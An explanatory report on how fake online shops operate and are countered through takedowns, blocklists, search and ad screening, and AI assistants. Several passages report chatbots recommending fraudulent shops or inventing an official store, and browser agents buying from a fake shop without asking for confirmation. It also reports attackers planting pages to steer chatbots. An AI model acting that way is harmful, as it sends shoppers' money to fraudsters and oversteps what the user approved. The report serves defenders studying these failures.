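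According to Akamai, the average phishing campaign lasted 48.3 days in the last quarter of 2025 and 22 days in the second quarter of 2026. Operators may be changing sites faster, but the decline could equally mean that defenders are removing sites sooner. *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Akamai partly attributes the decline to criminals using AI to vary their templates and evade detection. Akamai says security teams now use AI too, and that it has cut some investigations from days to less than an hour.

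Bolster's count of scam sites, which includes fake shops, investment scams and technical support scams, doubled from 3.2 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 6.4 million in the second quarter of 2026. If operators replace their sites more often, the number of sites can rise without a similar rise in criminals or victims.

### When faster removal hurts

The example shop in the break-even model makes $20 a day before fixed costs, so its profit depends on how long it stays open and what the operators lose when it closes.

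| Time open | Profit if the operators lose a $7 shop | Profit if they also lose $100 of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | −$6 | −$106 |
| 24 hours | $13 | −$87 |
| 56 hours | $40 | −$60 |
| 7 days | $133 | $33 |
| 22 days | $433 | $333 |

Defenders must close a $7 shop within about eight hours to make its operator lose money, but they have more than five days if the operator also loses the accounts. They can therefore do as much damage by making each closure cost the operator more as by closing shops faster.

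Suppose the operators always want one shop open and need six hours to replace it. They make about $19.50 a day if each shop lasts 22 days, and $10.40 if each lasts 24 hours. The faster takedowns cut profit by almost half, but defenders have to carry out 24 a month instead of one or two, and the registrar sells the operators 24 domains a month. CloudSEK's shoe store, which turned up on 62 domains in October and November, may be an example of this turnover, although nobody has shown that takedowns caused the domain changes.

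Advertising makes a sudden closure more costly. At 100 visits a day and $0.30 a visit, six hours of ads leading to a dead page waste $7.50, more than the replacement shop costs. The daily profit then falls from $10.40 to $4.40. Operators can avoid this loss by noticing the closure quickly and redirecting the ads to another domain they already hold.

In the model, visitors arrive steadily from the first hour. But a shop that sends a large batch of emails may earn most of its money on the first morning, so a takedown that evening would achieve little. A shop that relies on search results may wait weeks for its first customers, which gives defenders more time. The eight hours begin when people start to buy, so if a domain lies unused for three months before then, that time does not count.

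The NCSC has some evidence that fast takedowns can drive criminals away. It removed 459,000 fewer cryptocurrency investment scams in 2022 than in 2021, and suggests that attackers may have switched to other schemes because these sites lasted only about an hour. The collapse in cryptocurrency prices in 2022 could also have made the scams less tempting, but it cannot explain the whole decline, because takedowns had been falling since January 2021.

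Criminals may also respond by moving to slower hosts. Netcraft says takedowns have helped reduce the UK's share of the world's phishing addresses from 5 per cent in 2016 to between 1 and 2 per cent. This benefits British hosts, but British shoppers can open pages hosted abroad just as easily.

### Warnings before a site comes down

Browsers can warn shoppers about a fake shop while the registrar is still deciding whether to act. During a takedown, Netcraft passes confirmed threats to browser makers and other security firms, and it recommends in its guide that the most serious campaigns be blocked within an hour.

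Google Safe Browsing is the best-known list of this kind. Browsers such as Chrome, Firefox and Safari check web addresses against it and show a full-page warning when an address matches. The list focuses on phishing, malware and similar deception, so, like ICANN's rules, it is better suited to card-stealing clones than to shops that simply fail to deliver.

Blocklists also miss many harmful sites. Just over half of the FUNNULL domains that the FBI published ever appeared on the blocklists that Rose and Aaron's consultancy monitors. Those domains were used for several kinds of fraud, so coverage of fake shops could be better or worse. Blocklists may also add a domain only after the domain has had its most profitable day.

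In 2025 Google added a small AI model to Chrome that runs on the user's computer and checks pages for signs of a scam. At first it mainly targeted fake technical support pages. The model analyses the page the user sees, so cloaking works less well against it than against a scanner in a data centre. Fake shops are harder to detect, because a page that sells shoes may look the same whether or not the shoes exist.

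Internet providers can block sites for all their customers, whatever browser they use. In the UK, the NCSC's Share and Defend service collects harmful addresses from public reports, security companies and takedowns, and passes them to providers almost immediately. Its targets include fake retail sites, according to Computer Weekly. The service blocked almost a billion attempts to open scam sites in less than a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts*. One person may account for many attempts, so the figure doesn't show how many people the service saved from fraud. The service can block a site only after someone has found it.

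Any automatic warning can hurt an honest shop. A browser that blocked every shop FaDe flagged would have blocked 894 sites that ICS considered fraudulent and 332 that it did not. A small retailer could lose a day's sales before anyone corrected the mistake. A milder warning, such as a note that the shop is new and its owner unconfirmed, would do less damage when wrong, but more shoppers would ignore it.

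Public checking tools leave the decision to the shopper. Germany's consumer organisations run the Fakeshop-Finder, where anyone can enter a shop's address and get a red, yellow or green result. Scamwise offers a similar service in English. These tools can cover shops with invented names, and they can mark a shop as doubtful without making it unreachable. But they help only people suspicious enough to look up the shop. A search engine or ad network could run such a check on every shop before sending anyone there.

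## How do search engines and AI assistants keep fake shops out of their answers?

Search engines filter out spam automatically and can drop a fake shop from their results, so its operators lose free visitors. For more than a decade, operators have responded by sending searchers through hacked websites, which they can easily replace. AI assistants that answer questions from web pages now have the same problem. In a September 2026 test of three chatbots, about 5 per cent of the answers recommended a site that the testers considered risky.

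### How fake shops get into the results

A newly opened shop has no reputation with search engines, so it normally ranks far below established stores. Operators of fake shops can get around this by hacking a website that already ranks well. Shimamura, Matsugaya and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Black-Hat SEO Based Fake E-Commerce Scam Groups*, describe how this works in Japan. The attackers install malware that intercepts requests for the site's pages. When a search engine's crawler (the program that reads pages for the index) visits, the malware gives it a list of invented product pages, and the search engine lists them as part of the hacked site. If a shopper clicks one of those results, the malware redirects the browser to the fake shop.

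The owner of the hacked site may notice nothing. Shimamura and colleagues cite an earlier Japanese study, by Kodera and colleagues, in which 99.8 per cent of these sites redirected only visitors who came from a search engine. An owner who types in the address, or an investigator who copies it from a complaint, sees the usual home page. In its repair instructions for this "Japanese keyword hack", Google also warns that attackers often add themselves as owners in Search Console, the free tool that website owners use to deal with Google. They can then submit their own list of pages.

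Operators can buy an expired domain instead of hacking a website. Other sites may still link to the domain, and search engines count those links in its favour. BogusBazaar used expired domains, as did most of the .nl shops that SIDN's first detector flagged.

Operators can also generate huge numbers of product pages, each aimed at a search with few good results from honest shops, such as one for a discontinued boot in a particular size. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Karasawa, Takeshige and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of scammers who combine words such as "official", "in stock" and "deep discount" with topics in the news, including Expo 2025 in Osaka and the Japanese government's rice stockpile. When a product runs short, shoppers look beyond their usual stores, and a page that lists it as in stock has little competition.

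### What a search engine can do about them

Automatic detection is the defence that takes the least effort. Google's SpamBrain, a machine-learning system, checks pages and the links between them for signs of spam. It can keep a page out of the index or stop a suspicious link from improving a site's rank. But the system depends on what the crawler receives, so a site can mislead it by cloaking, which means showing the crawler a different page from the one shoppers see. Google can send a second visitor that looks like an ordinary shopper, but attackers may recognise Google's internet addresses and again hide the redirect to the fake shop.

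If the evidence is weaker, a search engine can demote a page instead of excluding it. Most people click on one of the first few results, so a shop on the fifth page of results gets almost no visitors from search. If the shop turns out to be honest, demotion also harms it less than removal, because a customer who searches for it by name may still find it.

Google's employees can also penalise a site by hand, which Google calls a manual action. The owner gets a notice in Search Console and can ask for a new review after fixing the problem. This lets an honest retailer recover after a marketing campaign that broke Google's rules, but the operator of a thousand fake shops has no reason to ask for one.

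A search engine can go further and remove a single page or a whole site from its index. A retailer whose site has been cloned can request this with a copyright notice, which applies only to the pages it names. When scammers have added fake shop pages to a hacked site, the search engine has to remove only those pages to avoid penalizing the site's owner. The fake shop stays online after removal, and anyone with a direct link can still open it.

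Google may also add a note under a search result saying that the site may be hacked. The note warns shoppers and alerts an owner who searches for the site. Once the owner has cleaned up the site, Google can review it and remove the note.

Google checks some merchants before their products appear in shopping listings, which show pictures and prices. A merchant who submits products through Google's Merchant Center has to open an account and prove control of the website. A fake-shop operator can pass that test without having any goods to sell, because the operator does control the shop's website. Google can suspend the account if the merchant misrepresents the business or its products. But Google can also take prices and pictures from the code of ordinary web pages, so a shop without an account may still appear with its products.

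### Google's rules on expired domains and mass-produced pages

In March 2024 Google added two rules to its spam policies that are directly relevant to fake shops. One prohibits "expired domain abuse", which means buying an old domain mainly to manipulate rankings with pages of little value to visitors. One of Google's examples is casino content on the former site of a primary school. Google still allows a new business to use an old domain for an honest site.

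The second rule prohibits "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. An earlier rule focused on automatically generated text, but this one applies whether software, people or both wrote the pages. It also covers operators who spread such pages across several sites to hide how many there are. Both rules still applied in 2026.

Google said these rules and a change to its ranking systems had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45 per cent. The figure is Google's own and covers all kinds of websites, so the effect on fake shops could be larger or smaller.

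Both rules depend on the purpose of a page, which makes them harder to enforce. A shoe shop on a bakery's old domain looks suspicious, but an honest shoe seller may have bought the domain because its name was short. A search engine could avoid judging the shop by ignoring old links to a domain once it has a new owner and a new subject. The bakery's domain would then give fake-shop operators no more advantage in search than a new one.

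Google also improves its spam filters in periodic updates. The update that began on 26 August 2025 took almost four weeks to roll out worldwide. Existing filters keep working during an update, but a new trick can stay profitable for a long time if a shop needs only eight hours to break even.

### What two studies found in 2014

More than a decade ago, researchers measured how well search engines and brand owners were countering these methods. Leontiadis, Moore and Christin analysed more than 5 million search results, mainly for queries about medicines, in *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (2014). Hacked sites that redirected visitors made up about 30 per cent of the results in late 2010 and almost 60 per cent at their peak in late 2012.

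Owners and hosts got faster at cleaning up hacked sites, and the median repair time fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 in late 2013. But the number of hacked sites grew considerably over the same period, so quicker repairs did not make the search results safer. The researchers saw the brokers in the middle of the chain as a better target. A few brokers handled most of the traffic, collecting visitors from hacked sites and sending them on to paying customers such as unlicensed pharmacies. Those brokers mostly used a handful of hosting networks.

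Wang, Der and colleagues studied sellers of counterfeit luxury goods in *Search + Seizure* (2014). Over eight months they identified 52 campaigns that manipulated the search results for 16 brands. They estimated sales by placing test orders and comparing the order numbers. If a shop gave out number 1,000 one Monday and number 1,070 the next, it had received about 70 orders in between.

Google's hacked-site warning appeared on only about 2.5 per cent of the poisoned results in this study. Brand owners also used court orders to seize the shops' domains. Two of the campaigns responded by redirecting their hacked sites to replacement shops, on average within one to two weeks. The hacked sites kept their places in the search results, so they sent visitors to the new shops instead. Wang and colleagues thought that search penalties and seizures could both hurt the sellers, but that search engines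 and brand owners were using them too slowly and on too few sites.

The percentages from 2014 do not describe today's search results, because search engines have since rebuilt their spam filters. The operators Akamai described in 2026 can open a replacement shop within hours, so a week or two without a working one would be a long interruption for them. Researchers can no longer cover the problem by watching 16 luxury brands, because DoppelCart alone copied more than 44,000 brands. But more recent data from Japan show that the method is still in use.

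### Seventeen groups in Japan

The Japan Cybercrime Control Center (JC3) collected 692,865 fake shops between 20 May 2022 and 31 December 2024. It found them by visiting hacked sites while posing as a search engine's crawler and then as a shopper. The shops used 105,286 domains, an average of six or seven shops per domain, so a registrar could close several shops by suspending one domain.

Shimamura and colleagues, who include police officers and Trend Micro employees, wanted to know how many groups were behind these shops. In 2024 they had connected shops through the malware on the hacked sites, but they had too few samples to cover all the malware. For the larger study they used traces in the shops themselves. They grouped shops that shared a contact email address, a server running the visitor-counting software Matomo, or an account number at 51.la, a similar Chinese service.

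This produced 1,118 groups. The researchers dropped the small ones and split large ones linked only by a single email address or 51.la account. They kept 17 groups with at least 200 domains and 2,000 shops each, which together made up about 78 per cent of the collection. The largest had 206,886 shops, or 30 per cent.

Some groups were active throughout the two and a half years. Four related groups each lasted less than four months, and three others became active only in 2024. Several groups shrank in May 2023, and another appeared the following month, apparently to replace them. A group that disappears from the data may therefore have changed its email addresses and carried on. There could also be fewer than 17 gangs, because two of the original clusters used the same Matomo domain and may belong to the same people.

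The two groups with the most shops also had links to a second fraud. In February 2025 Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency warned about shops that told buyers their order was out of stock and offered a refund through a payment app, then sent a code that made the buyer pay them instead. The agency reported losses of more than 680 million yen in about 5,500 cases, an average of roughly 124,000 yen. Of the four shops it named, two were in JC3's collection and the other two shared a domain with shops in the collection. A shop that seems to earn too little from its orders may therefore still cover its costs through refund fraud.

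Shimamura and colleagues suggest recognising fake shops by their Matomo servers, of which the collection contained only 36. Replacing a server that thousands of shops report to would take the operators some work. A search engine could follow a result to its destination and check for a known server, whatever the page was selling. But this would miss the second-largest group of shops, which used no Matomo servers and had 2,291 accounts at 51.la.

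Repairing the hacked sites is slow. JC3 gives its list to the police so they can contact the owners, but many owners are unreachable and new hacked sites keep appearing. A search engine can remove the invented pages without waiting for a reply.

### Searching for shops that keep changing

Police and consumer organisations cannot inspect a search engine's index, so they have to find poisoned results by searching. Karasawa and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the search terms. Their program started with six phrases, including "PS5 in stock" and "iPhone deep discount". It opened the top results and used a classifier, software trained on earlier examples, to pick out pages that looked like fake shops. One version searched for the same six phrases for three more rounds. The other took common words from the suspicious pages, added terms such as "deep discount" or "official", and searched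 for the new combinations.

With fixed phrases, the program reached an average of 30 websites. It found 29 of them in the first round, one in the second and none after that. With changing phrases, it reached 229, or 7.6 times as many. The researchers ran the fixed version twice and the changing version three times, and even the closest fixed and changing runs differed by a factor of 6.7.

Most of the 229 websites were probably not fake shops. The classifier flagged about a third of the pages in the later rounds, compared with a little over a fifth when the phrases stayed the same. Some of those flags must have been wrong, because on a test set of 42 examples the classifier flagged three of the eight harmless sites as well as every fake shop. Nobody checked its results in the main experiment.

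The comparison also favours the changing phrases because that version opened about 110 pages in each of the second and third rounds, while the fixed version opened about 35. Almost any new list of shopping terms would have led to new websites, so a test with randomly chosen terms would have shown how much the feedback contributed. Some of the generated phrases, such as "shipping in stock", were of little use, and the number of new websites fell from 87 in the third round to 29 in the fourth.

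The result for the fixed phrases is still a useful warning that a brand owner who checks the same few searches every week may find nothing new and wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away. A search engine has an easier job because it can check its own index for signs such as a dental practice's website suddenly gaining thousands of pages about handbags.

### Fake shops in chatbot answers

A chatbot that searches the web may read several pages and reduce them to one recommendation. Shoppers then don't see the other results, which might have made them suspicious.

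In June 2026 Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, reported that ChatGPT had linked to clones of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* describes a test in which Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags. ChatGPT answered with products, prices and links, some of which led to fake shops. The clones offered discounts of up to 80 per cent, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026). Ask Silver published examples but no error rate, so its findings don't show how often ChatGPT links to fake shops.

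Russell & Bromley was an easy target. It went into administration in January 2026 and became part of the retailer Next, which left the brand without its own official website. People kept searching for its shoes, and the clones had no genuine site to compete with.

Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that somebody might have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT by planting misleading pages in the data it relies on. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT searched the web and found the clones, as any search engine might. OpenAI said it had removed the fraudulent sites from its search index, which fits the second explanation better because removing a site from an index would not change what a model had learned in training.

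Planted pages can influence chatbots. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, recalls a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot-dog eater. As with the Russell & Bromley clones, there was presumably little on the web to contradict him.

*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) describes the largest test, by Podqi, a company that sells protection against counterfeits and so benefits from concern about them. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands in two rounds in September 2026 and collected 6,795 answers. It asked for online shops, alternative sellers and a brand's regional websites. Podqi did not say which model versions it tested, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

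Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, appeared to sell counterfeits or was an abandoned domain. Such sites appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's; the overall rate was about 9 per cent. An answer counted even if the chatbot mentioned the site only to warn against it.

| What the chatbot did with the risky site | Share of risky answers | Approximate share of all answers |
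|---|---|---|
| Recommended it as a place to shop | 57% | 5% |
| Mentioned it without a warning | 34% | 3% |
| Advised against it | 9% | 1% |

ChatGPT gave a warning in 24 per cent of its risky answers. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, the other two warned in only about 3 per cent of theirs. Gemini's lower rate therefore came from leaving risky sites out.

Questions about international delivery and regional websites led to risky sites in 16 per cent of answers. Sometimes a chatbot invented a regional shop for a brand that had none. In one case Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and called it "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items". Questions about smaller brands led to about twice as many risky answers as questions about well-known ones, which is worrying because fake-shop operators are moving towards smaller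 brands.

The abandoned domains in Podqi's definition are harmless until somebody buys them. After that, a chatbot that still gives out the address will send shoppers to the new owner. This makes expired domains more valuable, since a fake-shop operator could ask chatbots about hundreds of small brands, note the dead addresses in their answers and buy those domains.

The share of risky answers fell from 12 per cent in the first round to 7 per cent in the second. Two rounds in one month are too few to establish a trend, though the chatbots' makers may have fixed something. Podqi wrote the questions itself, so the figures do not measure how often real customers get such answers. Nobody counted how many people followed the links or lost money.

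Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports a much higher figure from Podqi, with more than 18 per cent of answers drawing on a "fake, infringing or invalid website". This count may also include pages a chatbot consulted but did not show, though the article does not explain the difference. The 9 per cent figure is safer to use because it comes with a definition and a breakdown.

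Focal News also reports that by 15 November Spokeo, a company that sells searches of personal data, had identified 65 fake shops imitating 60 brands, including UGG, L.L.Bean and Converse. Spokeo did not test chatbots, so its count doesn't measure how often an AI assistant would recommend one of these shops.

### Agents that buy from fake shops

Some assistants can also place orders. An agent that controls a browser can search, fill a basket and type in the customer's card number, so a fake shop may get paid without a person seeing the site.

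Guardio tested this in 2025 with Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity. The analysts used Lovable to build a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet refused or asked the user to finish the purchase. In others it put the watch in the basket, filled in the saved address and card details, and bought it without asking for confirmation. Guardio did not publish a success rate. Because the analysts chose the shop, the test didn't measure how often Comet would find such a site by itself.

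*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports on a larger experiment that followed in November 2026, covering 6,156 Christmas shopping trips by nine AI models. On 37 per cent of the trips, the model fell for a deal that was plainly fake. Only Claude Opus avoided it every time. If all nine had the same number of chances, the other eight bought the fake deal about 42 per cent of the time on average. The experiment tested fake deals rather than fake shops, and a real shop can also advertise a false discount. Still, the gap between the models suggests that the choice of assistant makes a large difference, and that a shopping agent can learn to turn down a bad offer.

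A fake shop that fools one agent may fool every customer who uses that agent, because two copies of the same agent are more likely to make the same mistake than two people are. Human shoppers differ in what makes them suspicious, and some will notice a strange address or a missing phone number. The shop's operators could also test it on the agent in advance and change the design until the agent buys.

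### What the assistants' makers check

Google and OpenAI responded to Podqi's findings by saying they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. According to Antipov, Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is always right. In these replies, none of the three companies explained what a shop has to prove before a chatbot recommends it.

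The companies check merchants more closely when they help with the payment. OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, starting with American sellers on the marketplace Etsy, and other merchants had to apply. Stripe supplied a payment token that worked for only one merchant and only up to a fixed amount. A dishonest merchant who got through the application could still fail to send the goods, but could not use the token to steal the customer's card number.

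A browser agent can buy from a shop that hasn't applied anywhere, because it fills in the same checkout form as a person would. Its maker can require the customer to approve each purchase, as OpenAI has done with its agent. This helps if the customer examines the shop before agreeing. A short message with the product and the price leaves out clues that might show that the shop is fake.

New payment standards help prove that a customer authorized a purchase, but they don't verify that the goods exist. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from September 2025, creates a signed record of what the customer allowed the agent to buy, such as a pair of boots for $60.

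An assistant could apply some of the checks that registries already use on shops. It could check how old the domain is, whether it has changed hands and whether the brand's main website links to the supposed regional shop. If the brand has no regional shop, the assistant should say so. These checks would take seconds. A false alarm would do less harm than a mistaken takedown, because the suspected shop would stay online and the assistant could recommend another.

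Shoppers can also spot some fake shops themselves. A Tom's Guide reporter who used ChatGPT to shop considers it a warning sign when a store turns up only in an AI assistant's answers. This check works best for established brands, because an honest new shop may also be hard to find elsewhere.

### What demotion does to a shop that buys ads

Search engines can take away only the visitors they send. The example shop in the break-even model gets 100 visits a day, earns $50 from them and pays $0.30 for each visit from an ad. Suppose visits from search cost nothing, ignoring the work of hacking sites or buying expired domains.

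| Source of the 100 visits | Daily profit before delisting | Daily profit after delisting | If the operators replace the lost visits with ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from search | $50 | $0 | $20 |
| Half from search, half from ads | $35 | $10 | $20 |
| All from ads | $20 | $20 | $20 |

Delisting does not affect a shop that gets all its visitors from ads, including the sponsored results beside ordinary ones. It hurts a shop that relies on search, but the operators can recover part of the loss by advertising, provided the shop earns more per visitor than the ads cost. If only 0.6 per cent of visitors bought something, instead of 1 per cent, the shop would make $30 a day from free search visits but nothing from ads at $0.30 a visit. Delisting would then put it out of business unless its operators found another source of cheap visitors.

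Search penalties therefore work best against shops that can't afford to advertise, which probably include many clones of small brands. The Japanese collection shows that many shops still rely on search, but it contains only shops that JC3 reached through hacked sites, so it can't show what share of all fake shops do.

Search results can also protect people who first saw a shop in an ad, because some of them look up its name before they pay. If the search engine has only removed the shop from its results, they may find nothing and assume the shop is new. A warning or a link to the genuine retailer that the shop copied would help them more.

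## How do ad networks screen advertisers, and what gets through?

A fake shop that drops out of search results can still attract visitors with ads, unless the ad networks reject it. Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, including 602 million that it linked to scams, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. The report doesn't include the number of scam ads Google missed. The security company Gen Digital examined ads on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, and linked almost a third of them to scams, although those ads made up less than 3 per cent of the times an ad was shown.

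### From sign-up to suspension

When an operator tries to advertise a cloned shoe shop, the ad network first checks the operator's account. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* says the company's AI models look at an account's age, behaviour and campaign patterns. The trade news site PPC Land adds that Google treats suspicious payment details as an early warning. These signals can expose someone who opens many accounts at once or reuses a card from a closed account, but they are less useful against an old account with a legitimate history.

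The network may then ask for proof of identity. This stops people who have no suitable documents, and it can catch an operator who returns under a name the network has already banned.

Next, software scans the ad's text and images. It can find a brand name that the advertiser has no right to use, a fake celebrity endorsement or a picture from an earlier scam. By the end of 2025, Google was checking most of its Responsive Search Ads, a common type of text ad, as soon as advertisers submitted them. Google's Keerat Sharma told the Associated Press that analysing an ad's contents once took seconds, minutes or longer and now takes milliseconds. But a scan may miss a fake shop advertising half-price boots that don't exist, because its ad can look the same as a real shop's.

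The network also scans the landing page, the page that opens when somebody clicks the ad. It can recognise a known template, a domain on a blocklist or a checkout form that sends card numbers to an unknown recipient. Cloaking is a serious problem here, as it is for search engines. The operator can also change the page after the network approves the ad, so the network has to keep scanning it while the ad runs.

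Google sometimes limits the reach of advertisers it doesn't know well, under a November 2023 policy described by Search Engine Journal. This can hurt a fake shop that has passed every other check. If the limit cut the example shop's visits from 100 a day to ten, the shop would need almost two months to recover its costs, including $100 for lost accounts. An honest new shop would have the same trouble finding customers.

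User reports can reveal what no scan can, such as an order that never arrived, but they come late because the buyer has to wait for the parcel. Google says it acted on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024. It doesn't say how many it received, so the increase could reflect better handling, more complaints or both.

If the network decides that the advertiser is dishonest, it can suspend the account, which stops all of its ads together.

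### What "over 99 per cent" means

Google says it caught 8.3 billion bad ads and stopped over 99 per cent of them before anybody saw them. That percentage excludes bad ads that Google never caught. If another 1.7 billion had run all year without Google noticing, the figure would still be over 99 per cent, but Google would have stopped at most 83 per cent of all bad ads in time.

People can easily leave out this limitation when they repeat the claim. In December 2026, Google vice president Courington told holiday shoppers in *6 tips to stay safe online and spot modern advertising scams* (2026) that Google had blocked over 99 per cent of "policy-violating ads" before they appeared. A reader could easily conclude that only one bad ad in a hundred gets through, although she also warns about fake storefronts and doesn't suggest that the problem is solved.

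One per cent of 8.3 billion is 83 million, so tens of millions of ads may have reached people before Google removed them. The television trade body VAB complains that Google doesn't report how long the scam ads ran or how many people saw them, according to MediaPost's *Google Is Not As Safe A Place To Advertise As TV* (2026). Television companies compete with Google for advertisers, but the complaint is fair, because an ad that ran for ten minutes adds as much to the total as one that ran for a month.

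The 602 million also covers much more than fake shops, including fraudulent financial offers. Google's breakdown lists 421.5 million ads for misrepresentation and 513,000 for counterfeit goods, but has no category for shops that take money and send nothing. One ad can appear in several categories. Google also doesn't count how many of the blocked ads were made with AI, because its rules concern what an ad does rather than how it was made, so its figures can't be used to tell whether AI tools have led to more scam ads.

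Meta instead measures the share of scam ads it catches before a user reports them. That share was 92 per cent of the 159 million scam ads it removed in 2025, according to the Irish site Mediastreet. This is a weaker achievement than stopping an ad before anyone sees it, since thousands of people may scroll past an ad before one of them reports it.

### ERIAKOS and the missing landing page

A 2024 campaign shows how a landing-page scan can fail. Recorded Future's *“ERIAKOS” Scam Website Campaign Screens Victims Based on Mobile and Ad Access* (2024) describes 608 domains with fake shops that advertised on Facebook. Most imitated a large online marketplace or a maker of power tools. One ad offered trainers for $20 instead of the usual $160.

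Only people who clicked on an ad from a phone saw the fake shop. Everyone else, including any reviewer who did not arrive that way, got an error page or, in one of Recorded Future's tests, an unrelated clothing store.

Meta blocked some of the ads and eventually suspended the account behind one of the shops, which had run 220 ads between 15 and 21 April. Recorded Future couldn't tell how much the hidden pages had delayed Meta's response, or whether victims' complaints had prompted the suspension. In the break-even model, a shop that loses $100 of accounts when it closes needs just over five days to recover its costs, so a suspension after five or six days would come at about the time the operators started to make a profit.

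The operators hid their pages well, but they registered all 608 domains through one registrar and the shops used just two IP addresses. These shared connections helped Recorded Future find the rest of the network. An ad network could look for the same connections among its advertisers' landing pages, even when the pages appear harmless.

### GhostVendors and the vanishing ads

In May 2025 somebody tipped off Silent Push about a Facebook ad from an advertiser calling itself "Millaeke", which offered a Milwaukee tool box at an implausibly low price. On 7 May Silent Push's analysts found Millaeke's ads in the Meta Ad Library, a website where anyone can look up ads running on Meta's platforms. Five days later, all of Millaeke's ads had disappeared.

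Silent Push's *GhostVendors Exposed* reports that Meta's Ad Library keeps ads about politics and social issues for seven years but shows other ads only while their campaigns are running. An advertiser who stops a campaign therefore removes the public record of it. Silent Push thinks the fake shops' operators stopped campaigns deliberately to remove that record, but they may simply have been moving on to a new page and domain, as short-lived shops do.

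The analysts had to continue without the library, so they searched Google for the exact product name in the shop's web address and found six more suspicious domains. They then used technical traits shared by these shops to connect over 4,000 domains, which imitated dozens of brands from Costco to small farms. They made no test purchases, so they inferred the fraud from the prices, the false brand names and the pattern of the sites.

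The case also exposed a weakness in Meta's review. Some ads from a page named "Rabx-B" displayed one domain and took the shopper to another. Honest advertisers also redirect visitors, for instance to count clicks, so a network can't ban redirects, but it can check whether the final address belongs to the same business as the advertised one.

Public records of ads are better in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep each ad in a searchable archive until a year after it last appeared. But if a platform removes an ad for breaking the law or its own rules, the archive must leave out the ad's content and the name of whoever paid for it. Investigators then lose some of their best evidence, so they need to save a copy of an ad before they report it.

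These archives are still useful for finding scams. Investigate Europe's *Investment scammers slip through cracks in EU Big Tech law* describes an Austrian team of four that searches Meta's library for fraudulent ads and asks for their removal. The team is a "trusted flagger", an organisation whose reports platforms must prioritise under the Digital Services Act.

### What outsiders find in the archives

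The largest audit, *The Scam Ad Machine* (Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues, 2026), covers 23 days of ads on Meta's platforms in the EU and the UK. It was done for Gen Digital, which owns Norton. Norton's *Meta scam ads* gives the totals.

| | Ads | Times shown | Average per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to scams, phishing or malware | 4.51 million | 304 million | about 67 |
| All others | 10.06 million | 10.46 billion | about 1,040 |

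Nearly one in three Meta ads in the archive led to a scam, a figure that made headlines. Users saw scam ads far less often than that suggests, because those ads accounted for only 2.8 per cent of the times an ad appeared. The average scam ad appeared about 67 times, compared with about 1,040 for the average non-scam ad. Meta may have stopped many scam ads early, or the operators may have spread a small budget over a huge number of ads. The audit's data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they cover all kinds of scams, not only fake shops.

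There is no equivalent count for the United States, where Meta doesn't publish the same data. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warns shoppers in general terms that social media platforms "don't always thoroughly vet" ads or advertisers (*Are ads on social media vetted or checked for scams?*, 2026).

Researchers at New York University and Radboud University examined Google's ad archive with a tool named AdLens. They collected 188,000 software ads and used language models to look for deception. This turned up 238 ads with fake virus warnings, 3,346 with false claims and 258 that hid who was behind them, together about 2 per cent of the sample, according to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported*. One ad with a false claim had run for more than two years and appeared 14.5 million times.

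The AdLens study covers software, so its 2 per cent figure is weak evidence about fake shops. But it shows that outsiders can check an ad network cheaply. The language models ran for less than 12 hours on a processor rented at $1.57 an hour, which cost under $19 in total. A consumer organisation could afford to repeat this for shopping ads every week.

When the researchers reported the ads, Google removed some and left others up even after acknowledging that they broke its rules. It said it couldn't review one ad that was still publicly visible in the archive. European consumer groups reported nearly 900 suspected financial scam ads on Meta, TikTok and Google between December 2025 and March 2026, and the platforms took down 27 per cent, according to eMarketer's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*. The groups chose the ads themselves, and some may have been legal, but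 it is unlikely that almost three quarters were.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had not done enough to protect users from fraudulent ads. The Commission said millions of these ads had drawn billions of views in the EU (Kitson, 2026, *European Commission says Meta still allows millions of fraudulent adverts*). It wants Meta to check advertisers better and make ads easier to report (Abdullahi, 2026, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*).

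### One ad or the whole account?

When a network finds a fraudulent ad, it can remove the ad or suspend the advertiser. Google removed more ads but suspended fewer advertisers in 2025 than in 2024. The yearly totals below come from PPC Land.

| Year | Ads blocked or removed | Accounts suspended | Ads per suspended account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.5 billion | 12.7 million | 433 |
| 2024 | 5.1 billion | 39.2 million | 130 |
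| 2025 | 8.3 billion | 24.9 million | 333 |

Google suspended 36 per cent fewer accounts in 2025 than in 2024, but still almost twice as many as in 2023, so 2024 may have been the unusual year. Only about 4 million of the accounts suspended in 2025 had links to scams, down from over 5 million in Google's report for 2024.

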